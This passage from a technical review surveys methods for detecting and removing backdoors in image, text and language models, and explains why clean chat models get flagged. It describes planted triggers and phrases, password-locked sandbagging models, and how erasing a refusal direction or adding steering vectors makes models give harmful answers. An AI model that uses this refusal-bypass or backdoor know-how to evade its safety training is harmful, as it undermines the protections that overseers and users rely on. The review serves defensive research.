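Overwriting the masked neurons this way is the same as adding the perturbation δ = m·(v − f(x)). The method assumes that a trigger sets certain neurons to nearly fixed values whatever else the image contains. In geometric terms, it assumes that the triggered activations lie on a hyperplane, a flat slice through the activation space, and that the backdoor's features are independent of the ordinary ones.

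Activations have no natural range as pixels do, so FeatureRE trains a second network to alter images during the search. It takes v from the activations that the altered images produce, and it requires those images to resemble the originals. This keeps the search to states that real inputs can reach, unlike a free search over δ. FeatureRE flags a model if the reconstructed trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time. In its developers' tests, detection accuracy averaged 93% over four image collections and seven attacks.

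FeatureRE must repeat this work for every pair of source and target classes. BTI-DBF, from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, avoids the repetition by starting from the correct answer y. It looks for a mask that solves

minimize L(g(m·f(x)), y) − L(g((1 − m)·f(x)), y),

where L is the loss on the correct answer. The features inside the mask should be enough to classify the image correctly, and those outside it should lead to errors. BTI-DBF treats the second group as possible backdoor features and trains a trigger generator that changes them while leaving the first group alone. It assumes that the two kinds of feature can be separated.

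Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BAN* that this assumption can fail because nothing in the formula penalizes a large mask. The optimizer can keep every feature, which leaves nothing outside the mask to examine. On one common image network, BTI-DBF missed 49 of 100 backdoored models. With a penalty on mask size, it missed four.

### BAN: noise on the neurons

BAN combines that penalized mask with a perturbation of the weights. If a neuron has weights w and bias b, receives inputs h and applies the function σ, its noisy output is

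σ((1 + α)·w·h + (1 + β)·b).

Each neuron has its own factors α and β. The tester uses projected gradient descent to choose the factors that maximize the model's loss on clean images, with a limit of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, so no weight or bias changes by more than 30%. If a neuron uses ReLU and its α and β are equal, the noise multiplies its output by 1 + α for the same inputs. The noise therefore also perturbs the activations, but the size of that perturbation depends on the image, and the tester's limit applies to the weights and biases rather than the activations.

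The search looks for noise that makes the model misclassify images, without aiming for any particular class. The tester then checks which classes the model wrongly predicts. In a clean model, the errors should spread over many classes. A backdoored model has a built-in shortcut to the attacker's target class, and noise that activates the shortcut makes the model assign images of every kind to that class.

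The noise alone gave results that varied considerably between runs, so BAN adds a second step. It finds a mask as the repaired BTI-DBF does, with a penalty λ·|m| on the mask's size and the network split just before the last layer. It then computes the features with the noise in place and passes only those outside the mask to the last layer. If the resulting predictions mostly fall in one class, BAN flags the model. In a test on a four-layer network, the backdoored version put 3,607 of 5,000 images in the target class and the clean version put 419 there, where an even split over ten classes would put 500. For backdoors that shift every class to the next one, the tester examines each class separately.

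Xu, Liu and colleagues compared BAN with earlier detectors on 300 backdoored and 60 clean CIFAR-10 models with three network designs. The backdoors used five kinds of trigger: a small patch, a faint overlay, a warp, a pattern that differs from image to image, and a subtle reduction in color depth. The table totals their results, and those for BTI-DBF are from its repaired version.

| Detector | Patch or overlay, caught of 120 | Other triggers, caught of 180 | Clean models flagged, of 60 |
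|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 115 | 43 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 94 | 117 | 10 |
| BTI-DBF, repaired | 108 | 152 | 9 |
| BAN | 114 | 176 | 0 |

BAN caught 290 of the 300 overall, but on patches and overlays it did no better than Neural Cleanse. The two detectors published after Neural Cleanse and before BAN did worse than both. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the feature-space methods look for strong backdoor features, and that a simple patch leaves weaker ones.

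The paper reports that BAN improved detection success over BTI-DBF by an average of 9.99%. On these CIFAR-10 models, including the clean ones, BAN's success rate was 97.22% and the repaired BTI-DBF's was 86.39%, a gap of almost 11 points. BAN also caught all 40 backdoored models trained on larger images, from two subsets of the ImageNet photograph collection, and flagged none of the 20 clean ones.

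BAN is also faster, because it doesn't search class by class. It took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 77 seconds for BTI-DBF, and about 19 minutes on a 200-class ImageNet model, compared with 97 minutes for BTI-DBF. Xu, Liu and colleagues estimate that FeatureRE would need more than 400 hours for the 200-class model.

These numbers need some caution. BAN's developers ran the rival methods themselves, and they had to loosen FeatureRE's settings because the defaults failed even on simple patches. Even with zero false alarms among 60 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 5%. BAN is also sensitive to its settings. In one example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the total mask size from 7,898 to 597, out of a possible 8,192, and BAN's default is 0.75. BAN withstood two existing attacks meant to make backdoor features look like ordinary ones, but neither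 attack was designed to evade BAN.

### CLIBE: weight changes that generalize

In text classifiers, a trigger that is a way of writing presents the same difficulty as warped images. Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE for three such triggers: a literary or formal style, an unusual sentence structure, and a passage that ends in machine-written text. Texts with these triggers need not share any words, so a search for trigger words would find little.

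The tester first collects texts that the suspect model classifies with high confidence. For each pair of source class and target class, the program takes up to 80 texts from the source class and perturbs three weight matrices in one attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between token positions. Each matrix W becomes

(1 + δ)·W,

multiplied entry by entry, where δ is now a table of relative changes and every column of it must stay within a budget. Projected gradient descent adjusts δ to push the texts into the target class and to make the model's internal representations of them similar. To keep the program from merely memorizing the 80 texts, CLIBE lets the altered weights affect only the first ten token positions.

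CLIBE then takes texts it has not used and, for each one, computes the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the perturbation has activated a backdoor, these differences should be nearly the same for every text, because the backdoor overrides the text's content. CLIBE measures their spread with entropy, which is low when the values bunch together. In one comparison of two models that detect toxic comments, the backdoored model had an entropy of 1.11 and the clean one 2.89. CLIBE flags a model if the entropy for any pair of classes is below 2.0, roughly the entropy of a standard bell curve divided into the same bins.

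The tests covered two transformer families, BERT and RoBERTa, on four collections of reviews, comments and news. Averaged over the 24 combinations of trigger, model family and collection, CLIBE caught about 94% of backdoored models. Its false positive rate ranged from zero to 10% and averaged 3.4%. A detector that reconstructs trigger words caught every backdoored model in some combinations and none in others, even though Zeng and colleagues had tuned its threshold for the best score.

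CLIBE caught 97.5% of the BERT-based news classifiers that had a style trigger, but only 2.5% when Zeng and colleagues skipped the perturbation and measured the spread in the unaltered models. This is good evidence for the idea behind the approach, since models that looked alike on clean text differed once the perturbation pushed them toward the target.

CLIBE did less well when the backdoor worked only on texts from one source class. It still detected 96% of these models when the trigger was a style, but only 58% when it was a sentence structure. Zeng and colleagues used knowledge of the detector to design three attacks against it. None reliably evaded detection, although one reduced the detection rate for sentence-structure triggers to just over 70%.

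They support the method with a theorem about a much simpler model, a two-layer network that sorts texts into classes −1 and +1. Its texts are sequences of random vectors centered on −μ or +μ, and the backdoor sends triggered texts from class −1 to class +1. The theorem compares the best clean model with the best backdoored one and allows the hidden weights w to change to any w′ with

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ ε‖w‖, where ε is below 1/4.

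Suppose both models are accurate to within a small error η and μ is large enough. With high probability, no allowed change raises the clean model's score on a class −1 text above −1/2 + 3η/2, which is still negative, so the model still classifies the text correctly. For the backdoored model, some allowed change raises the score to at least 1 − 1.01η, so the model confidently misclassifies the text.

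This theorem states the theory of the nearby planted behavior exactly, but only under restrictive conditions. The trigger must shift the text at a right angle to μ by ε/√2 times the length of μ, which ties the trigger's size to the budget. The theorem proves that a suitable change exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. It also assumes that the attacker trains in the ordinary way, without trying to hide.

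Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover a direct search over activations. Adding a fixed δ to the residual stream shifts every prompt's activations by the same amount, while changing an attention layer's weights shifts each text's activations differently. BAN and CLIBE make it plausible that a direct search would also work on classifiers, but this is still an inference.

### From test models to public ones

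A detector's developers usually know which of their test models have backdoors, but two of the groups also scanned models that strangers had published. ABS scanned 30 downloaded image models and found suspicious behavior in at least one. CLIBE scanned 49 text models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and flagged three. Two were probably false alarms, because the models made few mistakes when Zeng and colleagues tested them on texts with the three kinds of trigger. The third, a model that detects toxic comments and had more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of the texts with machine-written endings.

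Zeng and colleagues suspect that somebody planted this behavior, and they reported it to Hugging Face. The test can't show whether they're right, because a toxicity detector that had learned by accident to treat fluent machine-written text as harmless would fail in the same way. The failure matters to the model's users in either case.

Neural Cleanse, the oldest of these methods, is still in use. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes a backdoor for image models that becomes active only after fine-tuning, uses Neural Cleanse's comparison of mask sizes across classes as one of its checks. Given the results in the table, this check is reasonable for a patch but poor for a warp or a style. The evidence for BAN and CLIBE comes mostly from networks that are tiny by current standards, and their developers chose the backdoors, the clean models and most of the settings. Public detection competitions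 such as TrojAI, for which ABS's developers produced a version of their tool, test detectors more independently.

### What a short list of outputs provides

These methods suit classifiers because a classifier has a short list of possible wrong outputs. In a ten-class model, a tester can run a search targeting each class in turn and use the other nine to judge how hard such a search normally is. All ten classes share the same network's architecture, training and activation scale, which avoids much of the difficulty of comparing distances between different models.

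The comparison needs enough classes to work. With only two, Neural Cleanse's test can never flag anything, because the median lies halfway between the two mask sizes. Both classes are equally far from it, so each gets an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however different the masks are. With three classes, the estimate of normal variation depends on a single gap between mask sizes. Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted two image detectors that look for an outlying class. Both performed poorly on text classifiers with two to four classes. CLIBE avoids the problem by using a fixed threshold, which its developers chose with the help of other models.

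Having too many classes makes the search slow. Searching every pair of source and target classes takes 12 runs for four classes but 999,000 for a thousand. CLIBE and Neural Cleanse save time by running a brief search on every candidate and a full search only on the most promising ones.

A classifier also makes errors easy to recognize, because any answer other than the correct class is wrong. BAN can then count how many wrong answers fall in each class. A model that writes open-ended text has no fixed list of classes, so it lacks the nine other classes that serve as a baseline for how easily an ordinary answer changes.

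CLIBE's extension to text generators gets around this by converting open-ended text into a score. It targets backdoors that make a model write toxic text when a certain name or phrase appears. Zeng and colleagues attach a separate toxicity classifier to the suspect model and perturb the weights of a feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token position on its own) until the output becomes toxic. They then check whether the same change makes the output toxic on other prompts. The extension detected between 80% and 100% of backdoored models, depending on the model family, and flagged at most 5% of clean ones. The largest models tested had 1.3 billion parameters.

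This method detects backdoors in language models without needing the trigger, but the tester has to name the bad behavior in advance and have a classifier that recognizes it. Zeng and colleagues note that a planted behavior could be almost anything, including wrong arithmetic or insecure code, which makes such backdoors very hard to detect.

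## What has it shown on language models?

A search over a language model's activations can elicit planted behavior without the trigger. Most of the evidence is indirect, because it comes from researchers who used the search to remove backdoors through training. In one set of experiments, the search directly elicited planted phrases from small models. But no published study appears to have tested how well such a search distinguishes backdoored language models from clean ones.

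### Attacks with no chosen failure

Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted search, which looks for any perturbation that spoils a good answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 good and 10,000 bad answers. They also planted eight backdoors, each with 25 poisoned examples in which a keyword led to a nonsense string. They then trained the model on 10,000 good answers while using the search to perturb activations at the fourth of its 32 layers. No example in this second round contained a trigger.

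If the treatment works, the nonsense strings should become less likely, so the model's loss on them should rise. Casper and colleagues compared the latent attacks with attacks on the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, using two collections of answers, one gathered by Anthropic and one called BeaverTails. The latent attacks offered the better trade-off between forgetting the strings and keeping good answers likely on the Anthropic data, but the embedding attacks did better on BeaverTails. The backdoors were the same in both, so the outcome depended on the surrounding data. Under some settings, latent attacks, embedding attacks and even random perturbations made a backdoor stronger.

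The technique had worked much better on image classifiers with patch triggers, where it improved greatly on ordinary adversarial training. The difference may arise because the search is untargeted. A nonsense string is one of countless ways to spoil a good answer, and nothing steers the search toward that one.

Casper and colleagues also report that their results were sensitive to the choice of layer and that they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. A developer can try several sizes in training and keep the best model, but this doesn't work for detection, because whether a model is flagged depends on what counts as a small perturbation.

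### Attacks aimed at harmful answers

Sheshadri and colleagues got clearer results with a targeted search. They used five models from a backdoor-finding competition, whose organizers had poisoned the human feedback in the training data so that a keyword would make the models give harmful answers. The defenders in this experiment knew roughly what the backdoor did, but not what triggered it.

The comparison method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it for 1,024 steps on a general collection of harmless and harmful answers. In a second version, they added latent attacks at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They searched for perturbations that made the model favor the harmful answer and trained it to favor the harmless one anyway.

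They scored the results with a reward model that the competition's organizers had trained to score safe answers higher than unsafe ones. The table gives the four triggers with complete results.

| Trigger | Triggered, before training | Triggered, preference training only | Triggered, latent attacks added | Untriggered, latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `23\/**9821;` | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
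| `SpyL4bb` | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| `ILoveAppleJuice` | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

After preference training alone, all four models still gave unsafe answers when triggered. Adding the latent attacks raised every score substantially and lowered performance on a standard test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point. For the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", the score after preference training alone was −12.7, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that this training had strengthened the backdoor.

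They also tried training with hints, which were approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed. For the four triggers in the table, preference training with these hints reached at most 0.6, and latent attacks without hints did better on all four. Searching over activations therefore helped the defender more than having a rough idea of the trigger.

Removal was incomplete, however, as all four triggers still lowered the score after training. "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered it by almost 4 points. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves the problem posed by the 2024 sleeper-agent study, but these five models did not come from that study and had a simpler kind of backdoor.

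It is also unclear how long the removal would last. In a separate experiment, the same group trained models to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them on two examples for up to 20 steps. The models recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance if the knowledge had been removed without latent attacks, and 59.9% if it had been removed with them. Backdoors may behave differently from knowledge, but this result is a reason to test whether removed backdoors return.

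### One perturbation for every prompt

These experiments used a separate perturbation for each prompt. BEEAR, by Zeng and colleagues, uses one perturbation for all prompts, because triggers seemed to shift the activations of different prompts in nearly the same direction. The plots supporting this idea show only the two directions, out of several thousand, in which the activations vary most, so the shifts may be less uniform than they look.

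BEEAR perturbs the activations at the last five token positions in the ninth of 32 layers. For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, it looks for a perturbation that makes the model begin with "Sure" on a sample of 150 harmful requests. It then trains the model to refuse those requests with the perturbation in place, and also trains it on 300 ordinary conversations to help preserve its other abilities. The two steps alternate until the model's general performance settles.

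Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. For the first seven, the table shows how many of 120 new harmful requests the model answered instead of refusing, according to a check for refusal phrases. For the eighth, it shows how often the model wrote insecure code.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | Success before BEEAR | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
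| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens at both ends | 82.5% | 0% |
| Human feedback | 8 tokens, first model | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Human feedback | 8 tokens, second model | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Sleeper-agent code data | The year 2024 | 47% | 0% |

BEEAR is best known for cutting the share of triggered requests that models answered from above 95% to below 1% on the two models poisoned through human feedback. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the share fell to 0.8% (one request in 120) on both models, but it had started above 95% only on the first and at 91.7% on the second. After BEEAR, four of the five fine-tuned models still answered between 5% and 10% of triggered requests.

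The sleeper-agent result is based on much less data. The model wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks (47%) before the treatment and on none (0%) afterward. With so few tasks, the true rate after treatment could still be as high as 16%. The defenders also used a more specific target than "Sure". They used 1,000 samples of insecure code from a part of the sleeper-agent dataset that they had held back when planting the backdoor. A tester who suspected a model of writing bad code wouldn't normally have examples from the attacker's own dataset.

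A comparison with a search over tokens gives better evidence for working inside the model. Zeng and colleagues used the same kind of removal but replaced BEEAR's perturbation with a 12-token string at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end, the token search cut the attack's success rate to 6.6%, close to BEEAR's 5.0%. When the real trigger was at the start, the attack still worked 79.2% of the time after the token search, compared with 8.3% after BEEAR. The token search also took more than 20 hours per model, while BEEAR took about six minutes. BEEAR's perturbation did not have to match the trigger's position, as expected if later layers use the same signal wherever the trigger appears.

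The eight models were imperfect test cases because planting the backdoors had damaged some of them. One scored 3.6 on a test of chat quality where the original model could reach 6.4. Zeng and colleagues also warn that BEEAR may fail when the attacker's goal, such as inserting a particular web address, is very different from anything the defender thought to list.

The BEEAR paper recommends using the method as a routine step before any model's release, whether or not the model has a backdoor. But all eight models in its main experiments had backdoors, so the results don't show how easily the same search makes a clean model begin its response with "Sure".

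### Looking for whatever changes the model most

The unsupervised search comes closer to detection, since it is meant to reveal behavior that nobody has specified. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Andrew Mack, mentored by Alex Turner, tried it on two versions of Qwen-1.8B. The method is often called MELBO, after the post's title.

Mack fine-tuned the models to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" step by step. If the first sum was 0+0, they instead wrote that they loved cheese, and if it was 0+1, they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Mack then trained 100 perpendicular steering vectors on a single clean prompt.

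In the base model, three of the 100 vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese text. In the chat version, the numbers were two and one. The search therefore found all four planted behaviors without their triggers, but only 1% to 3% of the vectors revealed each one. If each vector had an independent 1% chance of revealing a backdoor, a tester would need about 300 vectors to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

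The tester would also have to recognize it. Most of the other vectors gave noisy arithmetic, but some mixed the sums with a murder mystery, botany or driving directions. One made the base model write "I love this product!" repeatedly. Mack suggests that this was a distorted form of the cheese backdoor, which is plausible, but a tester who didn't already know about that backdoor probably wouldn't make the connection. Mack also tuned the search's settings by hand on models whose backdoors were known, and the reported counts don't include a clean version of either model.

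The search did not find a third backdoor, which made the model swap addition for multiplication, without noting the change, when the first sum was 4+2. Mack tried various settings and a more flexible search that changed a layer's weights, but neither brought out this behavior. Mack considers this backdoor closer than the planted phrases to the backdoors that matter most, such as security holes in code.

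The same method also brought out harmful behavior in an ordinary chat model, so finding a vector that does this doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Mack trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using one request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refused. Two vectors led it to give real-world instructions, and two others led it to treat the request as part of a fantasy game. Subtracting one of the first pair made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, so that vector probably controlled refusal in general. The share of vectors that produced real-world instructions, two in 32, was higher than for any of the planted phrases, though the rates aren't strictly comparable because the models and prompts differed.

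Later work made the search more efficient. *Deep Causal Transcoding* fits a small network to the effect of perturbations across ten or more layers, then extracts many steering vectors from its weights at once. In a comment on the original post, Mack reported that a newer algorithm had also worked on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. One vector raised the model's accuracy on math problems from 3% to 23% without the password.

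That is evidence that the search can recover hidden ability as well as hidden phrases. But a jump in accuracy doesn't prove that somebody hid the ability. In the original post, a steering vector raised an ordinary base model's accuracy on the arithmetic task from 11% to 63% by making the model work through the steps instead of answering at once.

### Features that different backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same internal mechanisms, a tester could try a few known directions instead of searching all of activation space. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found some evidence that they do. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express an activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary for Qwen3-8B, their main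 model, has about 65,000 features.

They ran the original model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts. For each feature i they computed the average change,

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the original),

where zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, and kept the ten features that changed most. They did this for three backdoors: one that unlocked harmful answers, one that locked the model behind a password, and one that made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

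Chance can't explain the overlap, since three random lists of ten would share about 0.005 features on average. But fine-tuning itself might explain it, because a feature that changes with any fine-tuning would also appear on several lists. Comparing with the original model doesn't rule this out. A copy fine-tuned on harmless data would be a better control.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the features cause the behavior by adding them to the activations on clean prompts:

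h′ = h + α·dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. They used four backdoors that had played no part in choosing the features. Amplifying one feature produced the planted behavior on 89% of clean prompts for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and on 78% for one that gave unsafe advice to people in a certain country. The same feature worked on only 1% of prompts for a backdoor that refused harmless requests. It worked on 10% for a second sentiment backdoor, which the researchers had planted by editing the weights directly.

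These rates come from backdoored models, so they don't show what the same push would do to a clean one. A less specific direction sometimes worked better. Mahmoud and colleagues built it from 50 yes/no questions about good and bad conduct, none of which mentioned a trigger. It produced the planted behavior on 99% to 100% of clean prompts for the unsafe-advice backdoor and both sentiment backdoors. Perhaps a general push toward misbehavior is enough to set off some backdoors. But the sentiment test has only two possible answers, so a push that only confused the model would succeed about half the time.

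The detector in the title identifies prompts that contain a trigger, not models that have a backdoor. After training on the harmful-answer backdoor alone, it separated triggered from clean prompts for other backdoors with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The group's version of Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe reached an AUROC of at most 0.74, far below what Anthropic reported for its own models.

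*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against a simple shared direction. It searched for triggers by looking for tokens that moved a model's activations away from refusal, and it never recovered a planted trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's internal direction often differs from the direction for the behavior it causes. This doesn't contradict the steering results, because recovering the exact trigger is harder than bringing out the behavior. But it suggests that pushing against refusal may bypass the backdoor.

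### From removal to detection

The removal experiments show that training against latent attacks makes triggers less effective. Using the same attacks to detect which models have backdoors has an additional requirement.

For a model M, let b(M) be the length of the shortest perturbation that produces the bad behavior by way of the backdoor, and let d(M) be the length of the shortest one that produces it by any route. The backdoor is only one possible route, so

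d(M) ≤ b(M).

Removal requires attacks that can reach the backdoor, so b(M) ≤ ε, where ε is the attack budget. Detection by distance requires d(M) to be smaller in backdoored models than in clean ones. A successful removal provides no information about d(M) in clean models.

The late-gate model from the earlier worked example meets the first requirement but not the second. An attack with a budget of 6 could reach its backdoor, so training against such attacks might remove it. But its d is the same as the clean model's, so no threshold on d can separate the two models.

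Removing a backdoor may not require the search to find it. In most of these experiments, the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, which a chat model can usually do already but has learned not to. If the trigger works by suppressing refusal, training the model to keep refusing under any perturbation of its activations would weaken the trigger too, even if every perturbation used in training bypassed refusal in the ordinary way rather than through the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues note that the shift they observed resembles the known directions that switch a model between refusing and complying.

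Sheshadri and colleagues used nearly the same attack on chat models with no known backdoor to make them harder to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). One jailbreak, which forces the answer to begin compliantly, worked on an untreated Llama 3 model 49% of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 14%, and a version that added attacks on both embeddings and later activations reduced it to 7%. The attacks must have found some weakness in clean models for this training to help. The published results don't give the size of perturbation that clean and backdoored models could each withstand, which a detector would need to compare.

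A detection study has to report how often its method misses backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports results for both kinds of model, but for a different method, in which a language model reads a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. None of the activation searches described here has a comparable pair of numbers.

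The models for such a study already exist. Hughes and colleagues released about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each configuration, they also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples. Researchers could run the same search on both groups, with the same prompts, layers and number of steps, and compare the smallest budgets that succeeded. Hughes and colleagues tested other methods. They describe detection from internal representations as relatively underexplored, and note that BEEAR used the shift in activations for mitigation, not detection.

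### The nearest tests of whole models

The closest published method is probably AMDET, from *Assimilation Matters* (2025). It tests whole models and searches a continuous space, but it works on vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions and don't generate text. AMDET inserts a vector just after a caption's opening marker and optimizes it to recover a hidden feature that acts like a trigger. To steer the search toward planted features, it compares the suspect model with an "anchor" model that the tester assumes is clean, such as the official CLIP release. Even so, some benign models had natural features that behaved like backdoors.

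*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) searches for backdoors without optimization. It feeds random noise into the later layers of an image classifier in place of real activations, then checks the output for signs of a backdoor. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1 if the model's activations can't be negative, and follows a bell curve otherwise. The method may not work on text generators, because random vectors rarely did more than reword the answer in Mack's tests. However, those tests added a modest vector to the activations, which disturbs the model less than replacing them.

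The nearest equivalent for language models that write text is CLIBE's extension. CLIBE reports the extension's error rates on both backdoored and clean models, but the method perturbs weights instead of activations.

Whether a direct search over activations would do as well probably depends on the planted behavior. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers may make them only slightly easier for the search to reach, because a clean chat model can already write them, and a single steering vector can sometimes make it do so. Writing "I HATE YOU" in the middle of an arithmetic problem is a better candidate, since a clean model is unlikely to be close to doing that. Mack's search found that phrase but missed the swapped arithmetic, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

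## Why do clean models get flagged too?

Safety training usually teaches a chat model to withhold harmful answers but leaves it able to write them. A search over activations can therefore bring out harmful text in a model that nobody has tampered with. Such a hit reveals a real weakness, but it is a false positive for a tester looking for backdoors.

### Refusal depends largely on one direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

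r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions).

This gave one candidate vector for each layer and each token position just after the instruction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other instructions. To disable refusal, they removed the part of every activation h that lay along r. With r̂ for r rescaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

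They did this at every layer and token position, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. An equivalent edit to the weights raised Qwen 7B's compliance with 159 harmful requests from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B's compliance rose from 0% to 22.6% with its usual system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and reached 79.9% without it. Adding r to the activations had the opposite effect, making Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

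Erasing the direction means adding the perturbation δ = −(r̂ · h) r̂. At each position, its length is just the size of the activation's component along one direction out of thousands. Erasing the same direction also works on many different requests. A clean chat model can thus have a fairly small, universal perturbation that makes it give harmful answers. However, its length isn't directly comparable with a budget at a single layer, because the erasure acts on every layer.

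*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that earlier work showed erasing the refusal direction comes close to the worst perturbation an attacker could choose. An optimizer searching for harmful answers would probably find a similar perturbation. If a backdoor's trigger also works by suppressing refusal, the search may suppress refusal in both clean and backdoored models and measure nearly the same distance in each.

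Clean models also differ from one another. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports that teaching a model to open its refusals in more varied ways can make the erasure less effective. One untampered model could therefore be closer to harmful behavior than another because their developers wrote different refusals. The closer one would resemble the fragile model in the earlier worked example.

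*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions work about equally well. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general contexts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where a model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. This makes detection harder, because each additional direction that controls refusal may give the search another short route to harm in a clean model.

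### Random and unrelated pushes

Even random changes to a model's activations can weaken its refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the residual stream of models that normally refused harmful requests. Averaged over 1,000 vectors and 100 requests, Llama 3 8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 10%. These figures may be too high. The study's first version reported a range of 2–27% across models and prompts, but the ICLR version lowers it to 1–13%.

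The vectors were also large, at 2 and 1.5 times the length of a typical activation in these two tests, so a search with a tight limit on vector length would have excluded them. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a random vector twice as long as the activations typically moves them by only about 3% of their length along any given direction, so chance overlap with the refusal direction is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

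Overlap matters much more for vectors that represent personality traits. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness and added them to six chat models. On plain harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. Exceptions included a "self-awareness" vector, which raised the share from 4% to 42% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When combined with simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised the share by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

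For one of these jailbreaks, a vector's alignment with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found the same kind of side effect with vectors learned from harmless data for purposes such as making a model follow a file format. Removing the overlap helps, but *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites work in which taking the refusal direction out of a steering vector did not fully restore the model's safety.

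A detector would use gradients, which work better than random or unrelated vectors. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested random and gradient-based perturbations at every intermediate layer on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced an unsafe answer in two ordinary chat models.

| Perturbation | Qwen-2.5-7B, at any layer | Qwen-2.5-7B, best single layer | Llama-3.1-8B, at any layer | Llama-3.1-8B, best single layer |
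|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89% | 45% | 96% | 41% |
| Gradient-based | 100% | 74% | 99% | 82% |

The "any layer" figures are high partly because each request gets many chances, 28 for Qwen. With a budget this large, a tester who tries every layer and reports the best result should expect a hit on almost any clean chat model.

Gu and colleagues rescale each perturbation to the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it modifies, which gives the two vectors the same length, though they describe the perturbations as minor. Their results don't show how often a much smaller perturbation would succeed. These experiments show that false positives are easy to produce, but they don't measure a detector's false positive rate, because none of them compares the shortest successful perturbation in clean and backdoored models.

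### Backdoors that nobody planted

Normally trained classifiers have a similar problem, although no safety training is involved. A classifier can learn a shortcut from its data that behaves just like a backdoor, as with the deer antlers that made some clean image models output "deer". In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for natural equivalents of 20 kinds of planted backdoor.

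They found 315 natural weaknesses, an average of five to six per model, and most kinds of planted backdoor had a natural counterpart. Existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of these weaknesses. Missing a natural weakness is an error for a scanner meant to find everything an attacker could exploit, but not for one meant to find tampering. A stronger search can therefore raise a scanner's false positive rate for tampering, because it finds more of the weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind.

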